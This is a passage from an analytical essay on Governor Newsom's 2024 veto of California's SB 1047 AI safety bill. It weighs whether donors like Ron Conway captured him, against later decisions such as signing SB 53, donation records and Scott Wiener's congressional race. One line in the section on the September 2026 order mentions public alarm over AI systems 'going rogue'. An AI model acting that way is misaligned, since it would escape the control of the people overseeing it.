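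The most exaggerated claims were about start-ups. More than 130 founders signed Y Combinator's letter, which said that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software." But few start-ups would have reached the bill's cost threshold, or the lower one of $10 million for adapting a covered model. The threat of jail came from a perjury clause, which applied to people who knowingly lie, and Wiener later removed it.

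NetChoice's joint letter argued more carefully that a developer might not know whether the law applied, because the cost threshold depended on the average market price of cloud computing and large customers negotiate private discounts.

OpenAI's main objection was that regulating the most advanced models was a job for the federal government. In its letter of 21 August, OpenAI (2024) argued that biological and nuclear risks were matters of national security, and that states would compete with federal agencies for the few people who understood them. It accepted state laws on narrower subjects, such as deepfakes and bias in hiring. Wiener replied that he had no confidence that Congress would act. The companies' promises to the White House were voluntary, and Republicans had pledged in their platform to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI. Newsom sided with Wiener on this question,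 accepting in his veto message that California might have to act alone.

Lofgren's complaint that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy" was closer to the governor's reasoning. Wiener answered that a legislature that waited for settled standards would never pass anything, and that the bill relied on industry best practice so that its requirements could change as knowledge improved. Newsom's demand for empirical evidence resembles the argument in Lofgren's letter. He may have found it convincing, or may have adopted a talking point that Andreessen Horowitz had helped to spread.

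Trazzi, who documented the opponents' conflicts of interest, also concluded that many of them were sincere. At a party celebrating the veto, he met start-up founders who were worried about open source. He also interviewed critics with different complaints, including Gabriel Weil, who thought the bill was too weak because it lacked strict liability. Strict liability would make developers pay for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

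Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research team Google Brain, believed that governments should regulate applications of AI instead of the technology itself. In *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, Ng (2024) thanked the people he considered instrumental in defeating the bill. He named Li, Garry Tan, Marc Andreessen and several others, but not Conway. The omission proves little, since Ng said there were too many people to list, and he may not have known about private calls to the governor.

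### Share prices after the veto

Alexander tried to test the warnings of economic harm against stock prices. After the veto, shares in Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft rose by about 0.5% on average, the same as the Nasdaq. Prediction markets had given the bill a 33% chance of becoming law the day before the veto. If investors expected the bill to harm these companies, share prices should already have reflected about a third of that harm, and the veto should have reversed the loss. He saw no sign of such a rebound. By contrast, by his account, Uber's shares rose 35% when California's voters reversed the state's attempt to regulate gig work.

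The test could have detected only a very large effect. If investors had expected the bill to cost these companies 3% of their value, the veto would have lifted their shares by 1%, which is how much they move on an ordinary day. Uber was different because the rules on gig work threatened its whole business.

The choice of companies was also poor. Nvidia and TSMC are mainly chip companies, and Alphabet and Microsoft have many sources of income besides AI. The comparison left out Meta, whose open models were the most exposed to the bill, and could not include OpenAI, Anthropic or the start-ups, which had no publicly traded shares. Alexander argued that harm to start-ups would have shown up in Nvidia's price because they buy its chips, but they are only some of its customers. Even if Newsom was wrong about the harm, he could still have believed the bill would cause it.

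### Powerful supporters and the rival charge of capture

Newsom was going to disappoint wealthy and famous people whatever he decided. Elon Musk supported the bill despite having called Wiener an "utter scumbag." More than a hundred Hollywood figures, including Shonda Rhimes and Mark Hamill, also supported it (Fortune 2024), as did the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA.

The bill's famous supporters, including Elon Musk and Hollywood actors, probably had less influence over Newsom's decision than their fame suggests. Newsom had fallen out with Musk, who had moved to the right and threatened to take his companies out of California. The actors' union had already won the laws on digital likenesses that mattered most to its members.

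The opponents who called the bill itself an attempt at capture argued that safety rules would protect large AI companies, which could afford to comply, from smaller competitors. After the veto, Pelosi thanked Newsom for helping "small entrepreneurs and academia — not big tech — to dominate," according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Ng similarly warned that fear of speculative risks left room for lobbying that would enrich a few people.

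The companies' positions make this theory hard to believe. Google and OpenAI, which had opposed the bill along with Meta, publicly thanked or praised Newsom after he vetoed it. The bill's cost threshold also exempted most of their smaller rivals.

Anthropic's role fits the capture theory slightly better, because Wiener agreed to its request to limit the attorney general's power to sue. But that change made the law weaker for every developer, including Anthropic's competitors. The bill might still have helped some large companies by discouraging Meta from giving models away, but an accidental benefit would not be capture.

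### What research on contributions can add

*Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) reviewed nearly 40 articles on whether campaign money changes votes in Congress. The articles compared members' votes with their contributions from political action committees, through which companies, unions and other groups give to candidates. In three out of four cases, contributions had no statistically significant effect or appeared to reduce support for the donor's position.

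The remaining quarter is more than chance would produce. But donors tend to give to politicians who already agree with them, so money and votes can be linked even if the money changes nothing. Ansolabehere and colleagues tried to separate the effect of money from prior agreement, using the US Chamber of Commerce's ratings of House members from 1978 to 1994. In a simple comparison, an extra $60,000 from corporate committees was associated with a rise of at most 2 points on a 100-point scale, while a change of party moved the score by more than 30. When they instead compared each member's own scores over time, the effect of money disappeared.

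This supports the innocent explanation that Conway may have backed Newsom because Newsom already favoured the technology industry. It is much weaker evidence that donations had no effect on the veto. A committee could give a congressional candidate at most $10,000 per election cycle, and the average gift was $1,700, whereas Conway and others each gave more than $100,000 against the recall. The research also covered hundreds of legislators whose votes mostly followed their party and their constituents, while Newsom was deciding alone on a bill that had divided Democrats.

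## What Newsom's other decisions show

The two accounts of the veto disagree about whether Newsom sincerely objected to the bill's size thresholds and whether he would have vetoed the bill if no donor had wanted him to. They also disagree about whether an industry that merely persuades an official has captured him, which is a matter of definition. Newsom's decisions over the next two years provide some evidence on the first two questions.

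### The Carpenter and Moss test

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and David Moss of Harvard Business School set a demanding standard for claims of capture. They expect anyone who alleges capture to identify the public interest, to show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interest, and to show that the industry acted to cause this. They thought most people who alleged capture had made no serious effort to establish the cause. Their definition, as quoted in The New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, also requires that policy move in the industry's favour "consistently or repeatedly."

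A single veto cannot meet that condition, whatever the reason for it, so the claim that Newsom is captured in this sense has to be based on a pattern of decisions.

The public interest is the hardest part to establish. Carpenter acknowledges this in ProMarket and suggests looking at how it is represented in laws that Congress has passed and the president has signed. That is little help with a bill the governor vetoed. The bill's supporters can point to the legislature's votes and to polls in which they led even after respondents had heard the opposing arguments. But votes and polls can't settle whether SB 1047 served the public, because that depends largely on how likely an AI catastrophe was and how much the bill would have reduced the risk.

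It is easier to show that the outcome favoured the industry. The bill had passed, most of the large companies wanted it stopped, and Newsom vetoed it. The industry had also worked to stop the bill through letters, lobbyists and members of Congress.

It is much less clear whether those efforts caused the veto. Engstrom (2013), in the Harvard Journal of Law & Public Policy, observes that claims of capture depend on what the official would have done without the industry's influence, which is difficult to establish. It is especially difficult in Newsom's case. He warned against overregulation months before the veto, which suggests he needed little pressure, but by then he had spent decades among technology founders, who may have shaped his views.

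Persuasion can count as capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition. They require "intent and action" by the industry, and a letter or phone call is an action. *Regulatory Capture and Quality* models capture as an industry shifting an official's preferences, which is close to persuasion. James Kwak's chapter in Carpenter and Moss's book describes "cultural capture," in which regulators come to share an industry's outlook through social ties. Newsom's friendships would fit that description well.

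Capture requires more than a company persuading an official, because companies sometimes win with good arguments. The policy must also have moved away from the public interest, so people who disagree about SB 1047 will probably disagree about capture too. Yackee (2022), in *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, uses 41 regulations and guidance documents from the US Food and Drug Administration to argue that the losers of a policy fight apply the label differently from the winners. She expected losers to be more likely to call the process captured. Losers are sometimes right, but this is a reason to be careful with the accusation from SB 1047's supporters, who lost.

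Capture can also be partial. In the book's conclusion, Moss and Carpenter call it "neither absolute nor uni-dimensional" and criticise an older view that powerful firms inevitably buy their regulators and use them to keep out competitors. That view is closer to what the bill's opponents alleged about SB 1047 itself than to the charge against Newsom, which is that the industry prevented regulation.

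### "The last person on the call"

Newsom's own remarks are the closest thing to direct evidence of whether he would have vetoed SB 1047 without donors' opposition. The Los Angeles Times reports that, days before the veto, he said the bill had "created its own weather system" and "divided so many folks." He called it a rare bill where the decision depends on "who the last person on the call was" and how persuasive that person is.

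Someone who believes donors decided the veto can read this remark as close to an admission. If the last caller could settle the matter, the people who could most easily get Newsom on the phone had a large advantage, and Conway was probably one of them. The remark also fits badly with the veto message, because a governor who had concluded that the bill's thresholds were wrong would not need to wait for another call.

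But Newsom spoke of how persuasive the caller was, not how rich or how useful to his career. He may honestly have found it hard to decide on a bill that divided people he respected. After watching two AI leaders argue about the bill backstage at a conference, he said he took advantage of "opportunities like this," which may mean he was still listening to both sides.

The remark fits poorly with the strongest version of either account, because the last call should not have mattered if Newsom owed donors a veto or was always going to veto the bill on principle. But he may have been joking or pretending to be undecided. He had already complained publicly about the bill's "chilling effect," and no published record shows who called last.

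### SB 53 and the expert report

Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's second attempt at an AI safety law, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the law requires AI companies to make their safety plans public and to report incidents such as cyberattacks to the state. It also protects whistleblowers and creates CalCompute, the public computing cluster from the earlier bill.

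| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and $100 million to train | Models that took more than 10²⁶ operations, with the main duties only for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Liability | Damages and penalties if a developer's carelessness led to a catastrophe | No new liability for the harm itself; fines of up to $1 million for breaking the law's own rules |
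| Outside audits | Required every year | Not required |
| Ability to shut models down | Required | Not required |
| Industry response | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it; Anthropic gave qualified support | Anthropic endorsed it; several trade groups opposed it |

The first row makes it hard to take the veto message at face value. Newsom objected that SB 1047 left out smaller models, but SB 53 leaves them out too. It uses the same computing threshold and also exempts most smaller companies from its main duties.

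Newsom's defenders could reply that he had asked for an empirical analysis and had one by the time he signed SB 53. They could also argue that a gap in SB 53's coverage may matter less because the law mostly requires disclosure and was meant to do less than SB 1047. This second reply is not very convincing, because SB 53 also gives less protection against the large models it does cover.

That analysis came from the expert group he had announced on the day of the veto, whose leaders included Fei-Fei Li. Its final report, published in June 2025, recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices and that the state protect whistleblowers and collect incident reports. The experts considered training compute a useful measure for setting size thresholds, best combined with other measures. Newsom could have raised the objection sincerely in 2024 and dropped it after reading their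 advice.

Even so, the thresholds were probably not why Newsom vetoed SB 1047. If they had been, he would presumably have insisted that the next bill cover small models. The more important differences between the bills are in liability, audits and shutdown. The industry had fought the liability and shutdown provisions especially hard, and Newsom may have disliked them too because of his own worry about innovation.

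The experts' advice also gives the capture account some support. They favoured outside assessment of AI models, but SB 53 does not require audits. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lawmakers weakened SB 53 by trading away provisions on safety and liability after the technology industry lobbied them. Wiener knew from the veto of SB 1047 that Newsom might veto a stronger bill. That veto may therefore have helped the industry a second time, without any donor needing to call the governor.

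Newsom's decision to sign SB 53 is good evidence against the claim that he was too afraid of technology donors to sign any serious AI safety law. He was a year closer to a possible presidential campaign, and commentators were warning that signing the bill could lose him the industry's support. But the decision is poor evidence for choosing between the more careful accounts. Under a milder version of the capture account, he would sign once the industry had removed what it feared most. A governor acting on his own judgment, who wanted a narrower law based on expert advice, would have signed the same bill.

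### The chatbot veto

Two weeks later Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a bill on children's use of companion chatbots, which are AI programs that imitate a friend or partner. It would have barred companies from offering minors any companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or cause certain other harms. Newsom objected that the restrictions were so broad they might lead to a total ban on minors using conversational AI. On the same day he signed SB 243, a narrower law requiring companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts.

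The capture account easily predicts this veto, since technology trade groups had opposed AB 1064. The veto is harder to explain under the judgment account. Before he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom had signed laws on children's privacy and addictive feeds over the industry's objections, so he might have been expected to sign AB 1064 too. His complaint that the bill was too broad may have been sincere, and his signing of SB 243 makes that more believable, but the industry again avoided the stricter of two bills.

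On 10 September 2026, after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed 13 bills meant to protect children from technology, according to Kuang (2026) in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*. A governor who consistently sided with the industry would have been unlikely to sign so many.

### The September 2026 order

On 18 September 2026, nearly two years after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop safety regulations for AI. LAist reported in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) that the order revived parts of the vetoed bill and followed alarm about incidents of AI systems going rogue.

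This is the best evidence for the judgment account. In 2024 Newsom distinguished between demonstrable risks and hypothetical ones. If he meant this, he would be expected to reconsider once AI systems had begun to misbehave publicly, and he did. The order also suggests that he did not have a lasting objection to every part of SB 1047.

Someone who blamed donors for the veto would have expected Newsom to keep resisting regulation, or to make a gesture that put little burden on the industry. An order to agencies could turn out to be such a gesture, because it leaves the details to officials, the next governor can withdraw it, and it cannot by itself make developers liable for damages as a statute could. Public alarm also changed Newsom's political incentives. When voters are frightened, a presidential candidate may risk more by refusing to act than by annoying a few investors, so even a governor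 who had once given in to donors might have issued this order.

Newsom was by then finishing his last scheduled legislative session. In the month after the legislature adjourned, he also signed two bills that encourage more monitoring of AI models and several to limit the utility costs and environmental damage of data centres, according to CalMatters' *On AI, Newsom gives labor only some of what it demanded* (2026).

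Newsom's decisions on AI and work were mixed. On 30 September he signed several bills that unions wanted, including restrictions on using AI to dismiss workers and treat patients. When CalMatters reported on his decisions that day, he had not signed several others, including two that would have protected health care workers.

These decisions don't help much in choosing between the two accounts. A governor under pressure from the industry might sign only the cheaper half of the bills unions wanted, but so might one who thought the other half were badly written. Employers of every kind would have borne much of the cost, so any pressure on Newsom may not have come from technology investors.

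The motives that critics and defenders attributed to Newsom in 2024 remained at the end of 2026. Walters (2026) writes in *Artificial intelligence fears and profits play yin-and-yang roles in California politics* that the state's politicians were trying to get tougher on AI while depending on its stock proceeds to support the budget and perhaps a presidential run.

### Conway's later donations

If the veto was part of a continuing exchange of favours between Newsom and Conway, later donations might show signs of it. Follow the Crypto's *Ron Conway*, a page on a site that tracks political money, lists a $5,000 donation to a political action committee affiliated with Newsom on 3 September 2024. The legislature had passed SB 1047 less than a week earlier, and the bill was awaiting Newsom's decision.

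Nothing ties the gift to the bill, though the timing looks bad. The amount is tiny for Conway, who had given more than $100,000 to oppose the recall. It is also the most that federal law lets one person give such a committee in a year. Someone trying to buy a veto would have little reason to do it with a publicly disclosed donation.

Conway made a larger gift on 18 June 2025, when he gave $100,000 to Newsom's joint fundraising committee, which collects money for several political committees. SB 53 was then before the legislature, and Newsom signed it three months later. No public statement by Conway on SB 53 or any later AI bill has turned up, so his view of SB 53 is unknown. If he opposed it, a large and recent donation did not lead to a veto.

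Conway also gave heavily to other Democrats. In 2025 he gave about $2 million to a fund supporting the party's House candidates, and smaller sums to the campaigns of Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, who had both asked Newsom to veto SB 1047. He gave to dozens of other members of Congress, so there is no reason to see the gifts to Lofgren and Khanna as a reward for that request.

Conway's support for Leading the Future, the AI industry's political fund, reveals more about his views. Fortune (2025) named him as a supporter when the fund launched, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) still listed him among its backers the following May. Transformer's *Think Big* records that he gave $500,000 to Think Big, the affiliate that works in Democratic races. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* does not list him among the top donors to the main fund.

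Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* dates the gift to 21 October 2025, about three weeks after Newsom signed SB 53. It says the network's chief aim is a single federal framework that would override stronger state rules. Conway presumably sympathised with that aim and probably did not welcome a new state law on AI safety. Still, he was a minor funder, whose gift was about 2% of what Think Big raised. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave the network $50 million between them.

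Think Big spent $8.16 million against Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind an AI safety bill. It reported no spending for or against Wiener, who was running for Congress at the same time.

### Wiener's run for Congress

Wiener's campaign to succeed Nancy Pelosi gave anyone who wanted to punish him for SB 1047 an obvious opportunity. No published report shows that Conway either backed or opposed him. Other technology donors gave generously. Garry Tan, a leading opponent of SB 1047, evidently still found the bill's author acceptable. Mission Local (2026) lists Tan among the early donors to Abundant Future, a political action committee supporting Wiener. The Phoenix Project's *The Astroturf Network's Choice*, an attack on Wiener from a San Francisco campaign group, reports that Tan gave the committee $25,000.

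Wiener still wanted regulation much stricter than SB 53. His platform called for outside checks on whether developers met minimum safety standards, and large fines for those that did not. If companies paid the fines rather than comply, courts would be able to stop them from developing their models.

Part of the AI industry backed Wiener. *AI-funded group backs Scott Wiener for Congress with stunning $3 million gift* (Zhou, 2026) reports that he had support from Public First Action, which The Phoenix Project says gets most of its money from Anthropic. The Phoenix Project also accused Wiener of being captured by the industry. It called his AI law a "slap on the wrist" and claimed that the industry had looked for a friendly senator to write weak legislation. It gives no evidence for this claim, which is hard to reconcile with the industry's campaign against SB 1047.

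Pelosi endorsed Wiener's opponent, Connie Chan, a member of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors. Chan conceded on 4 November 2026, when Wiener led 55.5% to 44.5% with about 57% of the votes counted (Lopez, 2026, *Connie Chan concedes in congressional race to replace Pelosi*). CBS News also projected that Wiener had won, in *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi*. Campaign filings show at least $18 million in spending to support Wiener and $5 million to support Chan (Zhou and Gilman, 2026, *Scott Wiener's experience, money, head start put Connie Chan in a hole*).

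If Conway did threaten to ruin Wiener's career over SB 1047, he either did not try to or failed. This does not establish whether he made the threat, but it suggests that a politician could fight much of the technology industry over AI safety and still attract plenty of its money.
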